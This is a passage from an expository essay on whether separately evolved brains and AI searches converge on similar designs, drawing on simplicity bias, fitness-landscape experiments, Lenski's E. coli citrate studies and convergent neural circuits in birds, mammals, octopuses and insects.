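Random changes tend to produce simple forms. Suppose one structure appears whenever 10 particular letters of a gene are right, whatever the other letters are, and another needs 20. With four possible letters at each position, a random gene has a 1 in 4^10 chance of producing the first and a 1 in 4^20 chance of producing the second, so the structure with the shorter specification is about a million times as common. Symmetry also shortens a specification, because the same instruction can build several parts.

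Johnston and colleagues (2022) argued on these grounds that evolution has a built-in bias toward simple and symmetric forms, apart from any benefit they bring. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes strong evidence for this bias from RNA shapes, a model of how proteins fit together into larger complexes, and a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast. The bias can explain why symmetric protein complexes are so common.

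A similar bias seems to affect artificial networks. A modern network has so many weights that it can fit its training examples in a huge number of ways, most of which would give useless answers to new inputs. Even a rule that turns seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output can take 2^128 forms, because the inputs have 128 possible combinations and the rule can give either output for each. Training still tends to find rules that also work on new examples.

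*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) explains this partly by a bias towards simple rules. There are exponentially more complex rules than simple ones, but each simple rule corresponds to far more settings of the weights, and the two effects cancel out. A network can therefore learn a simple pattern when the data contain one. The strength of the bias depends on how researchers set up the network, so it does not apply equally to every system with adjustable weights.

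This result concerns what a network learns once its architecture is fixed. It gives a reason to expect different networks trained on the same data to learn similar rules, and perhaps similar representations. It does not show that a search among architectures would favour simple ones, let alone find the brain's. The evidence from evolution is more relevant in this respect, because genes specify much of the brain's architecture.

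### A measured landscape with hundreds of peaks

Random landscapes and computer models of RNA may not be typical of real fitness landscapes. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, therefore measured a real one. They edited nine letters of the *Escherichia coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine positions with four possible letters each allow 262,144 versions, and they obtained data on 99.7 per cent of them. They grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the drug and sequenced their DNA before and after to see which versions had become more common.

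Only about 18,000 versions produced a working enzyme, but the landscape had 514 peaks. Krug and Oros calculate that a completely random landscape with as many working versions would have about 644, so this one was nearly as rugged as a random one. Most of the peaks (408) were less fit than the bacterium's normal version, and only 74 were high, with resistance at least a hundred times the normal level.

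Papkou and colleagues simulated a million climbs from random starting points on the measured landscape, and 76.5 per cent reached a high peak. Older theoretical models predicted that most populations would get stuck on low peaks. The low peaks were numerous, but a typical one could be reached from only 28 versions, whereas a typical high peak could be reached from 69 per cent of the landscape. An average version had about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only two to low ones.

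All 74 high peaks also had either aspartic acid or glutamic acid, which are chemically similar, at position 27 in the enzyme's chain of amino acids. None of the other peaks had either. With the basins as they were, two climbs from separate random starts would both end at peaks with this feature about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent if every peak were equally likely.

The exact sequence varied much more. When Papkou and colleagues ran a thousand climbs from each of a thousand starting points, those from the same start reached about 30 different high peaks on average. The most common peak for a given start accounted for 36 per cent of the climbs. The outcome therefore looks predictable at position 27 but largely a matter of chance across all nine letters. Separately evolved brains could likewise share a broad principle but differ in the circuits that carry it out.

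The differences between the high peaks can matter later, because some also protect against a chemically modified version of the drug and others do not. If a doctor switched to that version, populations that had been about equally successful would start to evolve in different directions.

The task and the genetic code probably both contributed. The enzyme rarely functions without one of the two amino acids at position 27. The genetic code gives these amino acids similar codes, so a single mutation can turn one into the other, which helps join the high peaks into effectively one enormous basin of attraction. The peaks might be much harder to reach in a system that had the same task but stored its designs differently.

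It is unclear how far the result generalises. Nine letters of one gene are a very small part of any organism, and Papkou and colleagues deliberately chose a gene that mutations easily disable. The climbs were also simulated, whereas experiments that rerun evolution use living populations. There is also no agreed explanation for why many peaks and easy climbing occur together. Krug and Oros describe models that combine the two, including one in which bacteria that survive a drug better grow more slowly without it, but Papkou and colleagues found that their data did not fit such a trade-off.

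### When two searches have different biases

A bias makes two searches agree only if both have it. If the first search ends at the various optima with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, and the second with chances q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that they agree is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Two searches among the 93 optima could also favour different ones. If each ends at its favoured optimum half the time and spreads its other outcomes evenly, they reach the same optimum about 0.8 per cent of the time. That is less than the 1 per cent for two unbiased searches, and far less than the 25 per cent for two searches that favour the same optimum. A strong bias in evolution could therefore produce many similar brains, and an AI search with a different bias could still be less likely than an unbiased one to arrive at such a brain.

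Even closely related organisms may not share a bias. *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built* describes a site in a bacterial genome that mutates so readily that evolution there is highly repeatable. Silent changes to the DNA, which leave the protein the same, can create or remove this hotspot. So if two populations had the same proteins and needed the same adaptation, one could evolve predictably while the other did not. Engineers do not work with DNA, so they cannot inherit this kind of bias.

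Two searches may have different local optima, because a design is a local optimum only relative to the changes a search can make. An engineer who can replace a whole module in one step may easily escape a design that would trap a lineage limited to small mutations.

The best reply is that very different searches could share a preference for simplicity. This preference arises wherever simpler designs require fewer details to be specified and leave the rest free to vary, so it doesn't depend on the chemistry of DNA. Researchers have found it in molecules, models of gene networks and artificial neural networks. If brain-like designs are among the simplest that produce general intelligence, both evolution and AI developers might favour them, even if they share no other bias.

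However, a design's simplicity depends partly on the language used to specify it. The lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages provably differ by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But this amount can be larger than the differences in length between the designs being compared. A design with a short genetic recipe may therefore need a long computer program, and vice versa. For instance, a line of code in a convolutional network applies the same filter at every point of an image, but neurons have no easy way to keep thousands of distant synapses identical.

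The reply also requires evidence that brain-like designs are simple compared with other designs that would work. Neither search can use a simple design that fails at the task, so a preference for simplicity matters only among designs that can do it. Making the comparison would require knowing some of the alternatives. Whether hard tasks leave few alternatives is a separate question.

If there is such a preference, it probably favours some parts of the brain more than others. Byrnes suspects that one learning rule works throughout the cortex. Such a rule would need to be specified only once, however large the cortex grew, whereas each of the many innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem would need its own instructions. A shared preference for simplicity would therefore be a better reason to expect AI to rediscover the brain's learning rules than its innate drives.

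## Path dependence in replayed evolution

We can't rerun the history of life as we can a computer's climb on a fitness landscape. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding that history like a tape, erasing everything after some point in the distant past, and letting it run again. He expected the replay to produce very different life. He doubted that, even in a million replays, "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

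Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the many known cases of convergence. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His examples include bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms that independently evolved a motor to drive a whip-like tail. Species in both groups also evolved similar ways of living in extreme heat or very salty water. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris therefore suggests that microbes on other planets may be more predictable than one would think. If evolution can also reach only a few kinds of brain, the inference from animals to AI becomes much stronger.

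The philosopher John Beatty pointed out that Gould had described two experiments. In one, the tape restarts from exactly the same state, and contingency means that the same start can lead to different ends. In the other, someone first changes a small detail, and contingency means that the end can depend on the particular start.

Researchers test the first sense of path dependence by running several copies of a population from one starting point. They test the second by putting populations with different histories into the same conditions. The second sense matters more for AI because engineers start from a different point than animals did.

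### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. They live in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, someone in the laboratory moves 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The laboratory also freezes samples every 500 generations, and researchers can revive them to restart evolution from any of these points.

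After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had larger cells, grew faster and were much fitter than their ancestor. Most had reached very similar fitness. They often had mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same change to the DNA. Small differences in fitness persisted, which suggests that the populations were climbing different fitness peaks. These differences were larger when researchers tested the bacteria on other foods. Half of the populations had also evolved much higher mutation rates.

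Travisano and colleagues used these populations to test how much evolution depends on its starting point. After 2,000 generations, they took one clone from each population, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew all 36 on maltose instead of glucose. The clones differed greatly in how well they first grew on maltose, because they had adapted to glucose in different ways. After 1,000 generations on maltose, the populations' fitness had largely converged. Several later experiments of this kind gave similar results, although genetic differences often remained.

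Identical populations can also diverge sharply. For example, Collins and Bell grew five populations of algae under raised carbon dioxide and saw two very different responses.

### The citrate dispute

Lenski's medium also contains citrate, a potentially large food source that *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved a weak ability to feed on citrate shortly before generation 31,500. Stronger variants followed, and after generation 33,000 the population grew several-fold.

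There were two plausible explanations for why this took so long and happened only once. The trait might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that had spread for other reasons or by chance. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test these explanations. If one rare mutation was enough, bacteria from every period should be equally likely to evolve the trait, but if earlier mutations were needed, only later bacteria should evolve it at a noticeable rate.

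Researchers revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability to use citrate evolved again only in populations started from clones from generation 20,000 or later. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. At least one earlier mutation had apparently made the trait more likely to evolve.

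The decisive change used parts the bacteria already had. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication put a copy under the control of a genetic switch that works in oxygen.

Blount concluded that the earlier mutations had raised the rate at which citrate users arose. Later work found that competition was also important. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading then, with benefits so large that a rare citrate user could not have competed. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly beneficial again only after further changes, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on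 acetate, a waste product. By then, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the trait was rare only because of Lenski's conditions. They grew *E. coli* on citrate alone, or on citrate plus just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations. In the flasks with glucose or glycerol, they waited a week between transfers instead of a day, so most of the time only a citrate user could grow. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. Lenski's ancestral strain evolved the trait in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks. The four mutants whose genomes they sequenced had the same class of mutations as Lenski's.

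Blount and colleagues reply in the 2018 review that isolating such mutants required prolonged, intense and focused selection. They are right, but they thereby concede that the ancestor could reach the trait quickly when selection favoured it directly. The challenge, however, does not explain why later bacteria did better than earlier ones in the 2008 replays. Van Hofwegen and colleagues presume that preparatory mutations occurred in their flasks too. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how hard the sequence of mutations is to complete.

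Whether bacteria evolve to use citrate depends on which traits selection favors. When citrate is the only food, even a slight ability to use it is a large advantage, but when fresh glucose is added every day, bacteria that are better at using glucose can displace the citrate users. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) note that Lenski's other populations have still not evolved the trait.

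Once *E. coli* could use citrate, its evolution became more repeatable. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes new populations that researchers founded from citrate users and grew for 2,500 generations, some with citrate alone and some in the original medium. The populations acquired many of the same kinds of mutation. History had a large influence on whether a population evolved the ability to use citrate, but less on how it adapted afterward.

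Early fitness can also be a poor guide to which lineage will win. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually replaced a rival that had been fitter at first. Woods and colleagues replayed evolution from four early clones and found that those from the winning lineage were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. The effect of one such mutation depended on a gene in which the two lineages already differed. A search that kept only the best early candidates could have discarded the lineage that eventually won.

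### Simulated eyes and foragers

Simulations let researchers change the task while keeping the starting point the same. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved eyes in simulated agents. Each agent had "genes" that set the number and position of its eyes and the number of light sensors in each. A program mutated these genes, gave each new agent an untrained neural network, and trained the network on a task with rewards. It then used the agents' scores to choose the next generation. Every run started with variants of an agent with one eye and one light sensor.

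Some agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most had seven eyes spread around the body with four sensors each, which gave them a wide but coarse view. Others had to find food among similar-looking spheres and evolved two sharp, forward-facing eyes with 225 sensors each. Five runs of each task, with different random events, gave broadly the same results, so the task explains the difference between the wide view and the sharp one.

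Tiwary and colleagues then studied how the sharp eyes might acquire a lens. At first they allowed only the pupil to change, and it shrank until the eye was almost a pinhole, which gives a sharp but dark image. After 30 generations they also let a light-bending element in the eye mutate. Its first random shapes made vision worse, but it gradually became a focusing lens, and the pupil widened again. The advantage of this design is optical, since a lens can form a sharp image without shutting out most of the light.

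Other features came from the starting design and the rules of the simulation. All the agents were symmetrical, with eyes evenly spaced around the body's equator. The maze agents' sensors formed a horizontal row because mutations could add them only in that direction. Lenses could appear only once the researchers allowed the necessary mutations. The researchers also fixed the basic layout of the neural networks, so the experiment provides no evidence about which brain architectures would evolve.

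In early generations, some of the maze agents came close to the compound eye of a typical insect, which has many units that each contribute one point to the image. Most then evolved fewer eyes with more sensors in each, like those of strepsipterans, an unusual group of insects. Tiwary and colleagues think this happened because the simulation left out things that favour compound eyes, such as how tightly the units can pack together and how neurons combine their signals. Two searches with similar tasks can produce different designs if their physical constraints differ.

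These runs test whether the same start leads to the same end. They don't show whether agents that began with two sharp eyes would also evolve a ring of coarse ones in the maze.

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a simulation at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents with small neural networks lived on a grid, gathered food and water, and passed on mutated copies of their networks. The agents had no set goal and did not learn during their lives. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished after unlucky early events. Large worlds with tens of thousands of agents were more stable. Where food and water were far apart, agents with better sensors reliably evolved to make long journeys between them. A larger population reduced the influence of chance, but the sensors the researchers supplied still affected what evolved.

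### Close relatives and distant ones

Many lineages with different histories have also faced similar conditions in nature. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* describes how anole lizards on Caribbean islands separately evolved legs and tails of lengths suited to particular habitats. Similar sets of species evolved on several islands. This is impressive evidence for selection, but all these lizards are close relatives.

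Close relatives tend to live in similar ways, which exposes them to similar selection. They also share most of their genes and the processes that build their bodies, so mutations are likely to produce similar changes in them. Sometimes selection acts on variants that they all inherited from a common ancestral population. The lizards' similarities may therefore result partly from ancestry, even though each group evolved its legs and tail separately. The same could be true of similar brains in related animals.

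The woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, are much more distant relatives. Both dig grubs out of dead wood to eat. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grubs out with a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye chisels with its teeth and uses a long, flexible finger. Birds have no hands or teeth and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted the body parts it already had.

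New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its animals evolved in unusual directions. They include flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground. Blount and colleagues cite New Zealand as evidence against the idea that life on another Earth-like planet would closely resemble ours. They also list animals with no close counterpart elsewhere, such as elephants, chameleons and humans.

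We cannot learn how often convergence happens from lists like these. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, for example, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving them. Jonathan Losos, who has studied anoles, thinks biologists should stop adding to the lists and ask why convergence occurs in some cases and not others.

Closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones do, though there are exceptions, and when they converge they are more likely to use the same genes. In a survey of 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, Blount and colleagues found that populations with the same ancestor tended to evolve in parallel more often than populations with different ancestors. Selection was also less able to make populations converge if they had spent longer apart or had adapted to more different environments.

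The laboratory evidence is tentative because the studies varied too much for a formal statistical analysis. There are also exceptions in both directions. In one study of 230 yeast strains from a cross between two very different parents, later adaptation largely erased the effects of their different histories. In another study, two closely related viruses differed clearly in their capacity to adapt further.

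### Coarse and fine descriptions

How repeatable evolution appears also depends on the level of detail being compared. Lenski's populations are very similar in fitness, fairly similar in which genes changed, and mostly different in the exact mutations. The title of a 2013 virus study describes the same kind of pattern: *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*. The genotype is an organism's genetic makeup, and the phenotype is its observable traits. Likewise, birds, bats and insects converged on flight but evolved different kinds of wings.

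However, traits are not always more repeatable than genes. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023), both trait and genetic changes depended on the bacteria's starting genetic background.

Dependence on earlier steps doesn't always produce variety, either. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024), a study of *E. coli* that had run out of food, found both parallelism and frequent historical contingency, in the sense that one mutation is beneficial only if certain others came first. If nearly every population acquires mutation A, and A makes mutation B useful, then nearly every population may acquire B too, even though B's usefulness depends entirely on A. Showing that history leads to different outcomes therefore requires showing that the earlier steps vary.

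### A search that starts far from any animal

AI systems share no genes, cells or process of bodily development with animals. If the trend towards less convergence between more distant relatives extends to AI, a search would probably produce systems that share some abilities with animals, and perhaps a few broad principles, but not detailed structure. For example, they might learn from prediction errors without having anything like the brain's particular set of regions.

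This is a long extrapolation, and the trend need not continue indefinitely. Relatedness promotes convergence through what lineages share, such as genes and ways of living. Once two searches share none of this, greater distance between them cannot reduce convergence further. Any remaining convergence would have to come from the task, from general limits such as the laws of physics, or from a bias that both searches happen to share.

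The citrate experiments suggest one way engineers might overcome an unfavourable start. Under direct selection, a trait that had taken Lenski's bacteria about 31,000 generations to evolve often appeared within weeks, and developers can likewise reward the abilities they want. But when Van Hofwegen and colleagues tried strains that lacked the citrate transporter gene, none evolved the trait during the experiments. A search that rewards intelligence may similarly produce it sooner, but it will have to use the parts that engineers can supply.

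## Brains that evolved separately

Birds and mammals are the best-studied test of the first premise, that separately evolved brains have similar architectures. Their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal, lived about 320 million years ago, and both groups have since produced species that use tools, count and plan ahead. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

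### Karten's circuits and Puelles's embryos

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and their pallium consists mostly of clumps of neurons. Early twentieth-century anatomists took this to mean that birds act largely by reflex.

In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at MIT, traced the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. He found that the main part of the bird pallium, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), contains circuits like those of the neocortex. Input neurons receive sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons, which combine signals within the pallium. The integrators connect to output neurons, whose fibres leave the pallium for other parts of the brain. In the neocortex these three groups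 of neurons are layers of one sheet, while in the DVR they are separate clumps. Karten argued in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor.

A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and concluded instead that the two circuits had evolved separately. Structures inherited from a common ancestor usually develop from corresponding parts of the embryo, but the neocortex grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium and the DVR from a lower part. In mammals, that lower part produces mainly areas for smell and part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

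The shared circuit is homologous if Karten was right and convergent if Puelles was right. Birds have a second three-station circuit, in the hyperpallium. This region grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium, as the neocortex does.

### How the circuits form

In February 2025 three teams published studies in *Science* that tracked the cells. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. The researchers injected the developing animals with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that form just after an injection keep the label, so the researchers could later see where the neurons of each age had settled.

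The mature circuits are alike, but their neurons form in different orders. In the mouse neocortex, the output neurons form early and the integrators last. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form don't join the visual circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, neurons that form at the same time end up in all three stations. A single stem cell in the mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, whereas the DVR needs at least two stem cells in different places.

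These differences matter because development doesn't always change this much over 320 million years. The circuits of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, form in the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals.

In geckos, the DVR formed in the same order as in chicks, but the upper circuit seemed to form in the same order as the mouse neocortex, with output neurons first. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only eight gecko embryos and ran no statistics on them. Still, given this result, the upper circuit may be inherited, and its development may have later changed in birds. The case for separate evolution is therefore strongest for the DVR.

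### What the cells have in common

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, measured gene activity in about 92,000 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and 142,000 from embryos, and compared the results with data from lizards, turtles and mice.

Neurons are either excitatory, making the next neuron more likely to fire, or inhibitory, making it less likely. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear match in the mouse, as did excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, but most other excitatory neurons had diverged. One type of cell in the area where sensory signals enter the DVR looked less like the input neurons of the neocortex than like mouse neurons that process smell, so different cells appear to have evolved to do the same job.

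Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within a single brain. Neurons of the DVR and the hyperpallium differ in the embryo, but several types are almost indistinguishable in the adult. The researchers suspect that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the change. If so, cells can become alike because they do similar work, and similarity between adult cells does not prove a common origin. Some similarities probably do reflect a common origin, however. The researchers consider the input neurons of the hyperpallium homologous to cells in the middle layers of the neocortex.

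The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025), compared enhancers, stretches of DNA that control which cells use a gene. The researchers trained separate neural networks for humans, mice and chickens to recognise a cell's type from its enhancers. The networks trained on mammals could also classify inhibitory neurons and supporting cells from chickens. Excitatory neurons matched only loosely, with one chicken type resembling several mammalian types.

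Some of the shared DNA has hardly changed. An enhancer in *FOXP2*, a gene involved in learning speech and other skills, is 94.9 per cent identical in mice and chickens. Hecker and colleagues joined the mouse enhancer to a gene for a glowing protein and injected the combined DNA into mice. Cells glowed mainly in the striatum, a region beneath the pallium that helps animals learn actions. The chicken enhancer also switched on the glowing-protein gene in mouse brains.

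### Inherited parts in separate circuits

Marco Grillo, who worked with Rueda-Alaña, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Birds and bats evolved wings separately but not independently, because both built them from an inherited forelimb. Insects, which had no such limb, evolved a very different wing.

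Birds and mammals likewise inherited a thalamus, a pallium, a striatum, a hippocampus and most of their types of inhibitory neuron. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* concludes from turtles and geckos that the common ancestor probably had all the main subdivisions of the pallium. Because sensory signals came in from the thalamus and muscles were controlled through the brainstem, a chain of input, integrator and output neurons may have been easy to evolve. An engineer who starts without these parts has less reason to end up with the same chain.

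Common ancestry might even explain the whole circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way, and they admit they cannot definitively rule out homology. But evolution can preserve an organ while changing how it develops. The gut, for example, is homologous in all vertebrates but forms from different parts of the embryo in sharks, frogs and birds. The researchers reply that no brain circuit now regarded as homologous differs this much in its development.

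Evidence from more distant relatives is mixed. If the ancestor of birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from earlier vertebrates, we would expect amphibians to have it too, but nobody has described it in them. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* quotes a review that found no separate map for each sense in the amphibian pallium. But *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections of the neocortex back to the first vertebrates. According to *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, researchers disagree about whether fish have any counterpart to the neocortex.

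Specialists disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brains at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the study of chicks, mice and geckos, said that both were right. Much of this disagreement is about whether to compare the adult wiring or how it arose. Karten was right that the adult wiring is alike, and the new evidence supports Puelles on how most of it arose.

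### From a sensory circuit to intelligence

Geckos have the three-station circuit too, so although it may be necessary for intelligence in vertebrates, it can't explain why crows are more intelligent than geckos. The 2025 studies also used chickens and mice, so they provide little direct evidence about what changed in crows and apes.

One thing that changed is the number of neurons. Fessl, in *Reptiles are the real bird brains*, reports a study of reptiles, birds and mammals which found that neuron numbers rose significantly relative to the usual pattern only four times in more than 300 million years. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that may be necessary for complex cognition in birds and that evolved convergently in mammals:

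- many neurons in the parts of the pallium that combine information
- a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, to these areas
- patterns of activity that hold information in working memory

These features are more relevant to intelligence than the sensory circuit is, and an AI could have counterparts to some of them. But dopamine neurons were inherited from the common ancestor, so the third feature is partly a new use of existing cells.

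Layers seem to matter less. *Conscious birds* describes how researchers traced the direction of nerve fibres and found layers and columns in the bird's sensory pallium that anatomists had long missed. The areas outside the sensory pallium, including those a crow uses to plan, lack this organisation. Intelligence therefore requires neither six layers nor a neocortex.

A study from October 2026 compared decision-making in crows and primates. Two crows watched a screen on which some dots drifted left or right while others moved at random, and had to judge the overall direction. They made accurate decisions about twice as fast as primates, according to The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026). The study suggests that crows and primates nevertheless have similar decision-making circuits, according to *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed*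 (Bassi, 2026). Two birds are a small sample, but similar circuits would fit the pattern of similar working principles in differently arranged tissue.

It is harder to show that the demands of the task caused the likeness. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated networks that grew at the different rates they had measured in chicks and mice. The networks still developed similar spontaneous activity, and the researchers suggest that similar functional constraints shaped both circuits. But the simulated networks had no task, and the researchers had built the stations into them, so the simulation cannot show that other arrangements would have worked less well.

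### The octopus

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog has in its cerebral cortex. *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) describes the octopus's central brain as a doughnut shape around the gullet. Only about a tenth of the neurons are in the central brain, while around two thirds are in the arms and most of the rest are in two large lobes behind the eyes.

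An octopus's arms can control much of their own movement. In 2001 German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, and found that stimulating the arm could still make it reach out in the normal way, with a bend travelling towards the tip. Letizia Zullo and colleagues later stimulated the higher motor centres of the octopus brain and found no map of the body like the one in the mammalian motor cortex, where neighbouring points control neighbouring parts of the body. The large-scale plan of the octopus nervous system is therefore very different from ours.

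The octopus's memory system is more familiar. The vertical lobe sits at the top of the central brain, and in the 1950s Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young found that octopuses without it had trouble learning not to attack things that gave them electric shocks. In 2023 Flavie Bidel, Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues published a partial wiring diagram of the lobe based on electron microscope images. About 1.8 million fibres carry signals, mainly about what the animal sees and touches, to some 25 million small cells, which connect to only about 65,000 output neurons.

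The connections from the incoming fibres to the small cells grow stronger after intense activity and stay stronger for hours. Neuroscientists first found this effect, called long-term potentiation, in the mammalian hippocampus, where it is a leading candidate for how the brain stores memories. When Tal Shomrat and colleagues artificially strengthened these connections to their maximum, octopuses formed poorer long-term memories. So octopus and mammalian brains also have broadly similar learning rules.

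The details differ. In the hippocampus, potentiation usually depends on a receptor that detects when both neurons are active together. In the octopus, it does not need this receptor, and the gas nitric oxide seems to help maintain the potentiation. Nine tenths of the octopus's small cells receive input from a single fibre, so each copies one signal, whereas a typical neuron in a vertebrate memory circuit combines several. The cuttlefish, a relative of the octopus, has a vertical lobe with much the same plan, but its lasting changes occur at the connections to the output neurons.

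Common ancestry can't explain the vertical lobe, because clams and snails, which are much closer relatives of the octopus than we are, have nothing like it. It does explain many of the molecules that octopus neurons share with ours, including ion channels, glutamate and dopamine. In 2015 Caroline Albertin and colleagues found that one octopus species has 168 genes for protocadherins, more than twice as many as mammals have. These proteins help neurons form the right connections. Both lineages inherited a few such genes, which then multiplied separately in each.

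### Spreading signals out and gathering them in

Insect brains also have the vertical lobe's layout, in which a few fibres feed many small cells and these feed a few output neurons. A fruit fly sorts smells into about 50 channels, which connect to some 2,000 small neurons, called Kenyon cells, in each of two structures called mushroom bodies. The Kenyon cells then converge on only 34 output neurons on each side, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell.

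The cerebellum has the same plan on a larger scale. Its tiny granule cells make up most of the neurons in the human brain, and each large output neuron, called a Purkinje cell, receives signals from more than 100,000 of them. Several kinds of fish have cerebellum-like structures elsewhere in the brain. In some electric fish, these structures learn to predict the effects of the animal's own electrical pulses and subtract them, so the fish can sense other things.

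David Marr proposed in 1969 that the spreading makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. If two smells activated mostly the same channels and the output neurons received input directly from those channels, anything the fly learned about one smell would carry over to the other. But a Kenyon cell typically combines about seven channels and responds only when several are active together. There are nearly 100 million ways to choose 7 channels out of 50, so the two smells will tend to activate different Kenyon cells even if the wiring is random. The fly can then learn to avoid one smell without avoiding the other.

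The fly brain and the cerebellum also learn in a similar way, with a teaching signal that weakens recently active connections where signals converge. When a fly smells something and gets a shock, dopamine neurons respond to the shock, and the active Kenyon cells lose some of their influence on output neurons that promote approach. In the cerebellum, a separate fibre signals an error to the Purkinje cell, and the granule cells that were active just before lose some of their influence on it. In the octopus, learning instead strengthens connections where signals spread out.

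A calculation suggests that the task explains part of this likeness. In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues worked out how many inputs each small cell should have for the cells together to distinguish as many patterns as possible with a limited number of connections. Their answers were close to the real figures, about four for granule cells and seven for Kenyon cells. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance alone, because they derived the numbers from the task. The octopus fits less well, since most of its small cells have one input.

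In the same calculation, dense wiring becomes better if a teaching signal can also adjust the connections to the small cells. Most artificial networks learn this way, because backpropagation adjusts the weights in every layer. The spreading plan may be a good solution for a circuit that learns at only one stage, but it would be less useful to a search that can train all stages.

Shared ancestry is harder to rule out for mushroom bodies than for the octopus brain. In 2010 Raju Tomer and colleagues found that the developing mushroom bodies of a marine worm and the developing vertebrate pallium use many of the same genes in a similar spatial pattern. They proposed that both descend from a simple brain centre in an ancestor about 600 million years ago. Others reply that animals use the same genes to mark out body regions for many purposes, so a shared gene pattern need not mean a shared circuit.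 The cerebellum probably acquired its plan separately from the mushroom bodies, since it is a different structure from the pallium and is at most rudimentary in lampreys, whose lineage split off early from other vertebrates.

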